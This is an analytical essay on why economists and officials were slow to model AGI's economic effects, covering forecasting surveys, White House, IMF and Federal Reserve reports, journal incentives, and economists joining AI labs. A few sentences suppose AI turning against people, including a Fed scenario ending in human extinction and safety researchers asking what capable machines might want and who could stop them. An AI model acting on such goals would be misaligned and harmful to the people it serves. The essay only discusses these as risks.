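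### Superhuman machines in today's institutions

Critics argue that economists assume very capable machines but leave the rest of the economy largely unchanged. One reader commenting on the survey's summary complained that economists treat AI as an addition to existing ways of working. Warehouses and factories have shifts, aisles and layers of management because people work in them, and a company that used only robots could do without most of these. Jones and Tonetti's simulation similarly keeps investment in machines at 20 percent of output forever, even in the version where income becomes infinite by 2060. If machines earned such high returns, people would surely invest more.

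The policies the economists favored also suggest that many were picturing a familiar labor market. Seventy-two percent supported retraining workers who lose their jobs to automation. They expected retraining to raise labor force participation by one percentage point in the rapid scenario, a forecast that assumes there will still be many jobs to retrain for.

Economists can answer that institutions are often the weak links. A superhuman doctor still needs a license, and a superhuman architect still needs a building permit. Voters and professional bodies may prefer to keep people in charge even where AI is more capable. The guest on Forethought's podcast thought that such restraint would not last, because a country that chose slow growth would fall behind its rivals economically and eventually militarily. This is plausible over a few decades, but legislatures and courts could easily move too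 slowly for it to happen within the 10 to 15 years that Moll and Imas were writing about, or the seven years covered by the bet.

The critics have found a real gap in the models, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low. New institutions could remove bottlenecks, and frightened governments could create them. The respondents who expected the fastest growth in Karger and colleagues' survey also saw this problem, and some doubted that American GDP would still be meaningful or that the United States would still exist.

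### Why neither side persuades the other

Long discussion did not bring the two camps closer in a 2022 forecasting tournament, which suggests that they differ over more than facts or logic. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2026 survey, asked 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, and 80 AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert said 25 percent. Participants then read one another's arguments and could win rewards for predicting what the other group would say. Afterward the AI experts' median was still 25 percent, and the superforecasters' had dropped to 2.5 percent.

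The institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarize the other side's case in terms the other side accepted. Their forecasts did not converge either.

The Asterisk essay was written by a participant in the 2023 debate in the same magazine.

Matt Clancy, the skeptic in that debate, thought in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* that sufficiently advanced AI would probably speed up growth somewhat, but that growth of 20 percent a year was pretty unlikely. Tamay Besiroglu thought growth of 20 percent or more was pretty likely if AI could do every kind of human mental work. Three years later, according to the essay, both sides were still repeating the same arguments about bottlenecks and the spread of technology.

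The essay's explanation is that all the arguments are weak. For example, Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so a reader who already favors one set of assumptions has little reason to switch. People's initial beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence about how the world changes, almost none of which concerns AI.

Weak arguments can leave people far apart even when everyone reasons correctly. Suppose one person puts the chance of explosive growth at 5 percent and another puts it at 25. Both then learn something that is twice as likely to be true if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. The first should move to about 10 percent and the second to 40, which widens the gap between them from 20 points to about 30. To bring the first person to even odds, the evidence would have to be 19 times as likely, rather than twice.

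The two camps may be less neatly divided than the essay suggests. The AI experts in the 2026 survey included people from leading AI companies, yet respondents' growth forecasts generally stayed close to existing trends. The very high forecasts come mostly from company leaders, a few prominent researchers and the builders of particular models.

Better evidence may be slow to arrive. If automation continues at its historical pace, Jones and Tonetti's simulations show the same growth for 75 years whether or not machines will eventually do everything. But if machines throughout the economy start to improve as computers have, growth should pass 6 percent by 2030, which even a forecaster who began at 5 percent would have to take into account.

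## How did governments and international bodies describe AI's economic effects?

Officials have to decide what to plan for even if economists disagree about the next thirty years. The main official reports on AI, from 2016 to 2026, record what officials decided.

### Two White House reports

President Obama's White House published two reports ten weeks apart. The first, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came out on October 12 from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments. It covered regulation, research, fairness and weapons, with a few pages on the economy. In a passage reprinted in Robotics Law Journal (2016), the council defined general AI as a "notional future AI system" that seems at least as intelligent as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks." It saw "a broad chasm" between such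 a system and the narrow AI of the day, and agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that nobody would build one for decades. In the cover letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called human-level machines "very unlikely" within 20 years.

The council concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little influence on current policy. It reasoned that the government should do nearly the same things whether or not the worries were justified: address the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and fund long-term research. This reasoning is sensible for accidents, since engineers who learn to test today's systems will be better prepared for later ones. It works less well for economic policy, because a government that expected machines to do most work by 2036 would have reason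 to change how it taxes wages, how it funds pensions, and what it teaches children who started school in 2016.

The council also cited evidence less reassuring than its conclusion. In a survey of AI researchers, half the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, only four years after the date by which Holdren and Smith thought it very unlikely.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticized the report in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). The report's summary notes that many people had compared the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. Hibbard thought the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons. He suspected that the officials knew they were understating AI's impact and did not want to alarm the public, but he had no direct evidence.

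The second report, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, came out on December 20, 2016. Staff from the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the president's in-house economists, wrote it with four other White House offices. Jason Furman, who chaired the CEA, signed the cover letter with Holdren, Smith and two others. The report repeats the October report's sentence about human-level machines but changes "very unlikely" to "unlikely."

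Furman's team took its estimates from the two studies that already dominated the debate, Frey and Osborne's and the OECD's. It reported that estimates of the share of jobs threatened over a decade or two "range from 9 to 47 percent." The Oxford Martin School (2016), where Frey and Osborne ran a research program, announced two days later that their study had been cited.

The CEA sorted Frey and Osborne's probabilities by pay and calculated that automation would put pressure on 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40, and 4 percent of those paying more. Official advice about low-wage workers thus relied on the Oxford workshop's judgments, and the CEA's figures have held up as poorly as those judgments.

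To put the 9 to 47 percent in context, the team pointed out that shrinking and closing businesses already destroy about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, and that other businesses add slightly more. Those losses come to roughly 24 percent a year. If 47 percent of jobs disappeared over ten years, the extra loss would be under 5 percent a year, or about a fifth of normal turnover. The comparison is too reassuring, because a cashier who loses a job when one shop closes can usually find the same job at another, but automation can shrink the whole occupation. The team acknowledged that the outcome would depend on how fast the losses came and how concentrated they were in occupations that are hard to leave.

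The White House's December 2016 report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* recommended public investment in AI, more education and training, and stronger support for workers between jobs. It described most of these measures as worthwhile even without AI. It presented higher wages and more leisure as the most plausible result, but recommended that the government consider job creation programs and more generous unemployment insurance if AI displaced a significant share of Americans.

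A new administration took office a month later, and in March 2017 its Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, told an interviewer that the loss of jobs to AI was 50 to 100 years away.

### The World Bank and the robots

In its *World Development Report* for 2016, the World Bank used Frey and Osborne's approach to estimate that two-thirds of jobs in developing countries could technically be automated, though low wages and slow adoption would soften the effect. In *The Changing Nature of Work* (2019), it treated such figures as close to useless because estimates for the same country varied so widely, from 2 to 41 percent of jobs in Bolivia and from 6 to 55 percent in Japan.

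The World Bank concluded that fears of robots taking jobs were, on balance, unfounded, citing an estimate that technology replacing routine work had created more than 23 million jobs in Europe between 1999 and 2016. It advised governments to invest in children's health and schooling and to extend social insurance to the many workers who have no formal employer. It also promoted a new Human Capital Index, which ranks countries by how productive a child born today can expect to be, given the country's health and education.

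This was good advice for countries where many children leave school unable to read. But the index assumes that educated people will still be scarce and well paid when those children grow up, and AGI would break that assumption. The Bank wrote about industrial robots, online platforms and software that handles routine work, and did not consider how much the argument for schooling depends on machines staying that limited.

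### Forty percent of the world's jobs

The best-known official figure of the language-model period came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Its staff published *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* in January 2024, just before the World Economic Forum met in Davos. They estimated that 40 percent of the world's workers were in occupations highly exposed to AI. They also tried to separate the occupations in which AI would mainly help people from those in which it might replace them:

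| Countries | Highly exposed | AI more likely to help | AI more likely to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60% | 27% | 33% |
| Emerging markets | 40% | 16% | 24% |
| Low-income countries | 26% | 8% | 18% |

The exposure scores came from Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, who published them in 2021, before ChatGPT. They took ten uses of AI, such as recognizing images and modeling language, asked people how closely each one related to 52 human abilities, and then scored occupations by the abilities they need. IMF researchers added a second score for how well a job is shielded from replacement, based on features such as face-to-face contact and the harm a mistake would do. Judges and surgeons are exposed but shielded, while telemarketers are exposed without that protection.

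The IMF's most useful result was that rich countries, which have more office work, had more to gain and more to lose from AI than poor ones. This reversed the White House's 2016 expectation that low-wage workers would suffer most.

IMF staff called an occupation highly exposed to AI if it scored above the median occupation, so half of all occupations qualify by definition. The 40 percent is the share of workers in those occupations, and it varies by country. If AI became ten times better at everything and every score rose in proportion, the figure would still be 40 percent. The measure shows which countries have more of the relatively exposed jobs, but not how much work AI can do. Kristalina Georgieva, who runs the IMF, nevertheless wrote in a blog post that AI "will affect almost 40 percent of jobs around the world," and most newspapers reported the number in that form.

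The shielding score also rules out the most extreme case by assuming that people will keep wanting a human judge or surgeon because they do now. A month before the staff note, the IMF's magazine published an article by Anton Korinek on the AGI scenarios that he also modeled with Donghyun Suh, but IMF economists did not include AGI in their estimates.

### Washington after ChatGPT

The CEA returned to the subject in March 2024 with a chapter on AI, based on the task model, in the annual *Economic Report of the President*. To find the workers most at risk, it looked for occupations whose main activities AI could do and that required only fairly simple versions of those activities. It estimated that about one in ten American workers held such a job. The CEA reasoned that AI would replace people at simple versions of a task and help them with hard ones. This was a fair description of the chatbots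 of 2023, but it soon became outdated as the models improved.

In November 2024 the National Academies, which advise the U.S. government on science, released their report on AI and work. Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell led the committee, as they had for an earlier report in 2017. Its members included David Autor and the Harvard labor economist Lawrence Katz. The committee gave no headline estimate of AI's effects. It thought nobody could predict how AI would develop, and advised leaders to prepare for several possible futures and collect better data.

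The same month, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to study relations with China, urged lawmakers to fund a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to race to build AGI. The recommendation came within weeks of another official Washington body's view that the technology's future was too uncertain to forecast.

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, published a paper on AI and the federal budget in December 2024. It described how AI might change tax revenue and spending but did not estimate the total effect. In the office's later forecasts, AI raises total factor productivity by about 1 percent over ten years.

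A budget office has reason to study what happens to wages, because governments tax them more heavily than income from machines. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of national income and pay a 25 percent tax, while owners of machines receive 40 percent and pay 5 percent. Revenue is then 17 percent of GDP. If machines take over enough work to cut the labor share to 50 percent, revenue falls to 15 percent. GDP would have to be 13 percent larger to raise the same amount, far more than the 1 percent in the forecast. These tax rates are rough, but they show that a shift in who earns the income could affect the budget more than a small rise in growth.

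In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which compared AI to the Industrial Revolution rather than to mobile phones, the earlier comparison. Historians use "Great Divergence" for the income gap that opened in the nineteenth century between the countries that industrialized and the rest. The CEA asked whether AI might open a second one, and compared countries by their investment in AI, the quality of their models and how widely people used them. The earlier American reports had been mostly about workers, while this one was mostly about whether the United States would stay ahead.

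### Central bankers turn to scenarios

Central banks had started to consider extreme cases a year earlier. In February 2025 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described two hypothetical futures in a speech, one in which AI gradually improves existing work and one in which it transforms the economy.

That June, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of American income per person that included two technological singularity scenarios. In the benign one, machines end scarcity and income rises rapidly. In the other, machines turn against people and income falls to zero because humans are extinct. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for giving either scenario much weight, and expected AI to raise growth modestly for a decade.

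Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in 2026, went further in making AI a subject for the central bank. He told Congress that it was "perhaps the most significant change in our economy in my adult lifetime," FedScoop reported. He expected more work and higher wages if AI followed earlier trends, but added that this shock was probably larger than earlier ones. That weakens his forecast, since past trends are a poor guide to a shock unlike them.

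On November 16, 2026, Warsh opened a conference on productivity and jobs in San Francisco, and the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, published the remarks ten days later. Fed staff had begun to use simplified models to generate possible outcomes. Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, quotes Warsh's description of them: "These are illustrative scenarios, not forecasts." He thought many other outcomes were possible, "probably including one that will prove most accurate." EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026) summarizes the three he described:

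| Scenario | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and owners of capital share the gains | Stays above its long-run average | Close to full employment |
| Automation replaces some workers | Stays above its long-run average | Above the level of full employment |
| AI disappoints investors | Slows, then recovers without the expected productivity gains | Rises by more |

Of Fed Chair Kevin Warsh's three AI scenarios, the one in which AI fails harms workers most. If returns fall short after so much investment, share prices drop and the economy slows, with "a more notable rise in unemployment," as Rugaber (2026) quotes Warsh in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*. In the automation scenario, the trouble comes partly from labor market frictions, the time and cost of finding and training for new work, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3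 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). Frictions delay people's move to another job, but none of the three scenarios covers an economy with no other job to move to, or one in which wages fall while everyone stays employed.

### What "super intelligence" meant

Warsh used "SI", short for super intelligence, throughout the speech, which makes it sound more radical than it was. On September 29, 2026, President Trump had signed an order telling federal agencies to use that term in place of artificial intelligence. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order defines SI as whatever American law already defines as AI. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, such as an email spam filter. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days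 to draft a new definition for Congress, a deadline that fell 12 days after Warsh spoke.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect beyond human abilities, which does not yet exist. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported in December that some agencies still said "AI". Counting mentions of "superintelligence" in federal documents to measure official interest in AGI will therefore show a sudden jump in the fall of 2026 that reflects a change of vocabulary.

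The speech went beyond earlier official thinking only in its discussion of ideas. Electricity and the internal combustion engine led to decades of further inventions, but people had to think of them. Warsh suggested that AI might differ because it could help generate the ideas itself, and that growth could then stay well above its long-run average. He noted that American research effort had risen more than 20-fold since the 1930s while each researcher's contribution had fallen by even more. Aghion, Jones and Jones had modeled this argument about AI and growth in 2017. Warsh also acknowledged that productivity had not yet made a lasting break upward.

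The argument probably reached the Fed through people as much as through papers. Charles Jones is one of three leaders of the task force Warsh set up to study AI, according to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026). The others are Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive. Jones is on leave at Anthropic, so all three have a financial connection to the industry they are assessing. That connection doesn't necessarily push the group toward high forecasts, since Jones's own simulations show only modest economy-wide gains for decades.

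Warsh had previously argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without more inflation, which might allow the Fed to cut interest rates. Rugaber reported that many of Warsh's colleagues instead blamed data center construction for rising prices and were signaling support for higher rates. Both views could be right, since spending on data centers comes before any gain in productive capacity. But expectations of fast growth also tend to push interest rates up, which is another reason to be cautious about cutting them.

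### How far officials lagged

Official bodies took up research on jobs fairly quickly and research on full automation slowly:

| Research | Date | Official use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's jobs at risk | September 2013 | CEA, February 2016 | 2½ years |
| The OECD's task-based estimate | May 2016 | White House, December 2016 | 7 months |
| Exposure scores by human ability | 2021 | IMF, January 2024 | About 3 years |
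| Growth when machines can do all work | September 2017 | Dallas Fed, June 2025 | Nearly 8 years |
| Growth when machines produce ideas | September 2017 | Fed chair, November 2026 | 9 years |

The dates are approximate, since officials may have discussed an idea long before they published it, and the Dallas chart drew on a wider literature than the 2017 papers. The gap between the first three rows and the last two is too large to be explained by this imprecision. Part of the gap is reasonable, because officials can support an estimate of jobs at risk with data on today's occupations but can support a growth explosion only with a model.

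Politicians and science advisers outside the United States discussed general intelligence earlier. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that said AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. In the same vote, members rejected a proposal to tax the owners of robots to pay for retraining. Britain's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, published more than a year before ChatGPT, said the government took seriously the long-term risk of AGI that does not share human goals. In April 2023 China's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

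Britain also came closest to giving an early official account of how such systems might affect work. Before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. In one, companies automate so many jobs that unemployment rises and the public turns against AI. In another, a system becomes so generally capable that nobody can test all its uses. The scenarios were written to help officials think, and did not include projections of GDP, wages or tax revenue that a finance ministry could have used in a budget.

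## Why did general intelligence stay at the edge of economics for so long?

Few economists had studied full automation, so officials had little research to draw on. Nordhaus circulated his tests for a Singularity in 2015, and the 2017 Toronto conference produced several models in which machines do all work. But the NBER did not hold a conference devoted to the subject until 2025. Critics of the profession blame its journals or its training for the delay. Its defenders reply that waiting was sensible, given how often AI researchers had promised too much.

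### How much did economists write about AI?

Economists were already writing about AI before ChatGPT. Scopus, a large database of academic publications, lists only 11 economics papers from before 1986 that mention AI or one of its methods in the title, abstract or keywords. The share of economics papers that do so rose from 0.13 percent in 1986 to about 2.4 percent in 2021. Authors at highly ranked institutions were more likely to write these papers, so AI carried no obvious stigma.

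Most of this work, however, treats AI as a tool. A search for "neural network" finds both papers that use one to predict house prices and papers about how such networks will affect wages, and economists have mostly been interested in using them as a method. *Artificial Intelligence in Economics Research*, by Bahoo, Goodell and colleagues, reviewed 2,231 articles published between 1990 and November 2024 and sorted them into work on economic modeling, macroeconomics, stock and bond markets, prediction, and innovation. It had no category for general intelligence, although ChatGPT had been available for two years by the end of that period.

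AI also became common in conference programs late. *A Word Count Analysis of AEA and AFA Programs* (2025) counts the words in session names and paper titles at the annual meetings of the American Economic Association, the profession's largest gathering, from 2011 to 2025. "AI" first entered the 50 most common words in January 2025, in 29th place. That is fairly high, since many of the words above it, such as "evidence" and "policy," fit a paper on any subject. But "gender" ranked ninth and "trade" twelfth. The count may miss titles that spell out "artificial intelligence."

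At the same meeting, AI was "by far" the hottest topic, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *What America's top economists are saying about AI and inequality* (2025). Both accounts can be right, because organizers set the program months ahead and what people talk about changes faster. The story's title suggests that the talk was mostly about who gains and who loses, which economists had been discussing since 2014.

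So the profession wrote a good deal about AI and very little about AGI. Simple ignorance of the technology can't explain that.

### Do journals punish new subjects?

In 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia published a study of 281,102 economics papers from 1985 to 2025. The study ranked each paper against others from the same year by how heavily it used newer phrases, counting only two- and three-word phrases that appeared at least 250 times in titles and abstracts. Papers with newer language had more than twice as many citations as papers with older language. But after an adjustment for citations, journal articles with newer language were 50 percent less likely to have appeared in a top journal.

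Leading universities decide whom to promote largely by counting articles in a few top journals. A young economist who read these results might reasonably conclude that work on a new subject would attract readers but not lead to a permanent job.

The adjustment for citations makes the second result hard to interpret, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that editors don't care whether a paper's language is new. Being in a top journal doubles a paper's citations, and so does new language:

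| | Older language | Newer language |
|---|---|---|
| In a top journal | 100 citations | 200 citations |
| In another journal | 50 citations | 100 citations |

In this example, all the papers with 100 citations that use older language are in top journals, and all those that use newer language are elsewhere. The editors therefore look hostile to novelty although they are indifferent to it. Real citation counts are much noisier, so the distortion would be smaller, but it could account for part of the 50 percent.

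The study also doesn't test papers about AI separately. It counts only phrases that appear at least 250 times, so a subject as rare as AGI probably had no effect on the result. Individual cases are better evidence that journals resisted the subject. Nordhaus, for example, waited more than five years for publication. Economists who model AGI have complained that referees dislike unfamiliar assumptions and that small changes to an established model are much easier to publish. But Jones's paper on growth and extinction appeared in a journal only a year after he circulated it.

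The Philadelphia data count against another common explanation, that economists are slow to notice what is happening in the world. Academic mentions of the "COVID crisis" peaked two quarters after mentions in *The New York Times*, though work on the global financial crisis took longer, about two and a half years. On average, phrases about policy took 4.6 years to climb from half their peak to the peak, while phrases about statistical methods took 10.4. On some subjects, including venture capital and deposit insurance, academic interest came before the newspaper's.

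All of these were things that already existed. AGI was a forecast, and economists have no comparable habit of responding to forecasts.

### Evidence about things that have not happened

Methods for separating cause from coincidence spread through economics from the late 1990s to the late 2010s, a change that economists call the credibility revolution. Before it, many had doubted that statistical work could show whether a policy did anything. One of the most popular methods, difference-in-differences, compares a group that something affected with a similar group that it did not:

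effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (other group after − other group before).

The study of customer support agents and Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of commuting zones with more and fewer robots use the same logic. Their results are far more trustworthy than forecasts based on opinions about what machines can do, as the history of the 47 percent figure shows.

Economists can't compare outcomes before and after AGI because it doesn't exist yet. Even if it did, there might be no unaffected group to compare against, because a technology that can do all work would affect everyone. The method is also slow. In one study, customer support agents started using an AI assistant in 2020, but the study didn't appear in a journal until 2025, when software several generations newer was on sale. Joel Becker, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, called applied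 studies of earlier AI systems "very much not first-order" in *Economists, mobilize*, an appeal to his former profession.

Becker is right that such studies reveal little about AGI, but economics also includes growth theory. Growth theorists need no data on the future, and they had working models by 2017. However, macroeconomics, where most growth theory belongs, makes up a shrinking share of published research, according to work that the Philadelphia Fed cites. Ambitious students in the 2010s typically learned to look for natural experiments.

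Economists can study events decades away, as Nordhaus did in the work on climate change that won him a Nobel Prize. But climate economists could take temperature projections from physical models that most climate scientists accepted. In 2017, an economist who wanted a date for AGI had surveys in which AI researchers' estimates differed by many decades. This lack of consensus probably mattered more than any rule about methods.

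### Two centuries of false alarms

Economists learn early that people who predict mass unemployment have been wrong. English weavers smashed textile machines in the 1810s. John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment" in 1930, though he expected it to pass. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission on automation because so many Americans feared for their jobs. Employment grew over the long run after each episode.

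The textbook explanation is that the alarm rests on the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any task done by a machine is lost to people. But cheaper production leaves customers with money to spend on other things, and someone has to make those things. The standard illustration is the history of bank tellers until 2010.

The textbook argument relies on two claims, that the amount of work isn't fixed and that people will do the new work. The first is right. The second was a safe assumption with looms and cash machines, because a weaver replaced by a loom could become a railway clerk, and a loom couldn't do that job. AGI, by definition, could do the new job too. An economist can therefore accept that work is unlimited and still expect wages to collapse, as they do in the last rows of Korinek and Suh's example. Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate,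 made the point in the early 1980s by comparing workers to horses, which had plenty to do through the age of railways and telegraphs until engines could do the pulling as well.

Two hundred years of failed predictions are therefore good evidence about machines that do some tasks, but very weak evidence about machines that do all of them. Few economists made this distinction in print before 2022, probably because every machine they had studied could do only some tasks.

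### Does an economics education make it worse?

Some AI safety researchers argue that training in economics makes people worse at thinking about AGI, partly because of the vocabulary it teaches. Students learn to divide inputs into labor and capital and to class software as capital, along with injection-molding machines. In most problem sets, capital makes workers more productive. AGI would count as capital in a company's accounts, yet it could start companies, learn trades it had never practiced, and operate robots. In those ways it would resemble labor, except that a factory could make more of it.

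The complaint is true of many papers, but not the best ones. Korinek and Stiglitz modeled machines as additional workers in 2017. Some economists now propose a different division of inputs, into hardware that does physical work and software that processes information, whether in a brain or on a chip.

The safety researchers also think economics students learn to expect markets to settle down. When immigrants arrive, wages hold up because the demand for labor grows with the supply. When a factory makes more of a product, experience lowers its cost. AGI would combine both effects. Suppose an AI worker costs $100,000 to build and earns $60,000 a year, and so pays for itself in 20 months. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by a fifth, then after ten doublings there are about a thousand times as many AI workers and a new one costs about $10,700. If earnings have held up, it pays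 for itself in about two months, so companies still have reason to build more.

Economists answer that a market can balance at every moment and still grow explosively, and that shortages of chips or electricity would raise costs again. Explosive growth follows from ordinary growth theory, which economists know well, though someone who took only the usual introductory courses might not recognize it. Restrepo rules it out in his own model only by assumption.

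The safety researchers also object to using gross domestic product (GDP) to track AI's effects, because a technology can transform daily life and hardly move GDP if its output becomes nearly free. Moll and Imas use the same fact to argue that growth will stay moderate. Either way, economists who report only a growth rate leave out much of what noneconomists want to know.

Their remaining complaint is that economics courses show that trade is better for both sides than isolation, but rarely compare trade with taking what the other side has by force, which has often left the stronger side better off. People who know the history of colonialism would ask at once what very capable machines might want and who could stop them. Jack Hirshleifer and a few other economists did model the choice between producing and fighting, but the subject stayed out of introductory courses. Most models of AGI assume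 that property rights survive. Restrepo's proof that workers as a group gain depends on this assumption, because workers must be free to produce on their own.

Economists disagreed about these charges. Some accepted them, including a professor who has long objected to the division between capital and labor and who finds that colleagues tacitly assume AI will always be a tool in human hands. Others thought the charges uncharitable, since most academics in every field doubt that superintelligence will arrive within a decade or so. The safety researchers granted that many computer scientists and neuroscientists are just as mistaken about AGI, but argued that timing can't be the whole disagreement. They noted that people plan for the climate of 2100, and said that anyone who truly expected superintelligence within 50 years would treat it as a central fact about the future.

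In *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, Ferguson (2026) blamed both technologists, for being too optimistic about the benefits of AI, and mainstream economists, for "tunnel vision."

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists and AI specialists expected almost the same AI progress by 2030. This is rough evidence that an economics education doesn't keep people from seeing what AI might become, since otherwise the economists should have expected much less progress. But they answered three years after ChatGPT appeared, and economists who agree to a long questionnaire about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The survey can't rule out that training mattered in 2015.

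### Private agreement

*Economists, mobilize* raises the further possibility that economists kept quiet about what they believed. Becker wrote that the risk of being thought a crank is worth taking, and that he knew tenured professors in top-ten departments who privately agreed with him. He hoped for a "preference cascade," in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. He also reproduced his colleague Tom Cunningham's argument that AI has a better than one-in-ten chance of surpassing people at virtually all nonphysical tasks within ten years, that this would be an unprecedented shock, and that economists should therefore treat it as urgently as they treated Covid-19 or the Second World War.

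Becker doubted that many economists would reject this reasoning. Economists in the 2026 survey gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario at least as extreme by 2030, so most could accept the claim about probability. But they expected annual growth of only 3.5 percent in that scenario, which is hardly a shock without precedent, so they would probably reject the claim about its size. Their public caution therefore reflects a real belief about the economy, and not only fear of embarrassment.

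Fear of speaking out still seems to have played some part. When *We Must Act Now* gave economists a safe occasion to speak, the number of signers grew almost tenfold within days. We would expect that if many economists had been waiting for others to go first, although the statement's mild wording also made it easy to sign.

By Cunningham's account, about half the papers at the 2025 conference on transformative AI dealt with AI that already existed, even though the organizers had required participants to assume transformative AI. The economists who wrote these papers had tenure or good prospects of it, and nobody could have called them cranks for accepting a premise they had been assigned. Habit is a likelier explanation than fear, since economists are used to working with data, and there is data on existing AI.

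### Economists leave for the companies

Some economists broke with the mainstream early but stayed in academia. According to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026), Korinek turned from financial crises to AI in 2015 and built a successful career on the subject. In 2026 he was leading research at Anthropic and warning that fully automating AI research could bring a growth explosion within three years.

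Technology companies had long hired economists. *Economists (and Economics) in Tech Companies* (Athey and Luca, 2018) reported that hundreds of people with doctorates in economics had joined the industry in five years, to work on problems such as pricing and the design of online marketplaces. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reported in July that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading professors since May. Alex Imas of Chicago went to Google, and Korinek and Charles Jones went to Anthropic, all on leave from their universities. These new recruits study how the industry's products will affect everyone else.

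The companies offer pay, computing power and data that universities can't match. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) finds that the top 1 percent of AI scientists who publish from industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a premium that has grown fivefold since 2001. Scientists who move to industry publish less and patent more. The figures don't cover economists, whose offers are probably smaller. Joining Anthropic also didn't stop Korinek from publishing scenarios for transformative AI with his coauthors.

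What economists lose is harder to measure. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him papers their new employers would not let them publish, though he didn't name the firms. He compared the academics to climate researchers at Exxon. Molly Kinder, who left Brookings to run an organization on AI and workers, expected the three professors to push for more data but worried that they could no longer speak freely. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's in-house think tank, said the think tank's research improves public data even when the findings reflect badly on AI.

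Chatbot usage data may be less valuable than they look. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI for a time and left in May, told policymakers at a summit in India that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT give only partial information. They can't show whether the worker's employer is about to replace them with an agent.

These departures came after the subject had become respectable, so they can't explain the years of neglect, but they do change economists' incentives. In 2015 an economist who wrote about AGI risked their reputation, and by 2026 the same work could lead to a job with stock options. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School thought the possibility of such a job was already narrowing what researchers choose to study. If he is right, the next generation of economists may take AI companies' claims too seriously, after a generation that mostly disregarded them.

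### The case for having waited

Until recently, economists who discounted ambitious forecasts about AI were usually right about the next few years. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky each predicted human-level machines within a generation, and both were wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025.

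Economists were also following the technical consensus more closely than their critics acknowledge. The White House's first AI report, in 2016, relied on private-sector experts who also thought general AI was decades away. But it cited a survey of AI researchers whose answers would have justified some economic work on general AI. One percent of the NBER's working papers would have been about a dozen a year, and the NBER probably issued fewer than that on AGI in every year before 2022.

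Another defense is that economics has little to add about extreme cases such as human extinction or the end of scarcity, because neither leaves people with scarce resources to allocate. That reasoning leads to little more than the Dallas Fed's chart of a benign and a fatal singularity. It overlooks the cases in between, where machines can do all work but land, energy and compute are still scarce. Restrepo, Korinek and Jones found a lot to calculate in those cases.

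Between 2022 and 2025, AI improved while journal standards and the textbook treatment of the lump of labor stayed the same, and economists who had dismissed AGI began to write about it. They needed no new theory, because the economic models had been presented in Toronto in 2017. The organizers of the 2025 conference went from a draft agenda to a full program in ten months. The speed of this change is the best evidence of what had held economists back. It suggests that most had stayed away because they thought AGI was improbable, and that they raised their estimate when they saw better machines, as their training in evidence would lead them to do.

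Waiting did little harm to theory, since a model from 2017 works as well in 2025, but economists can't go back and collect data that nobody recorded. Jones and Tonetti, for example, had to rely on a chatbot's estimates for their history of automation.
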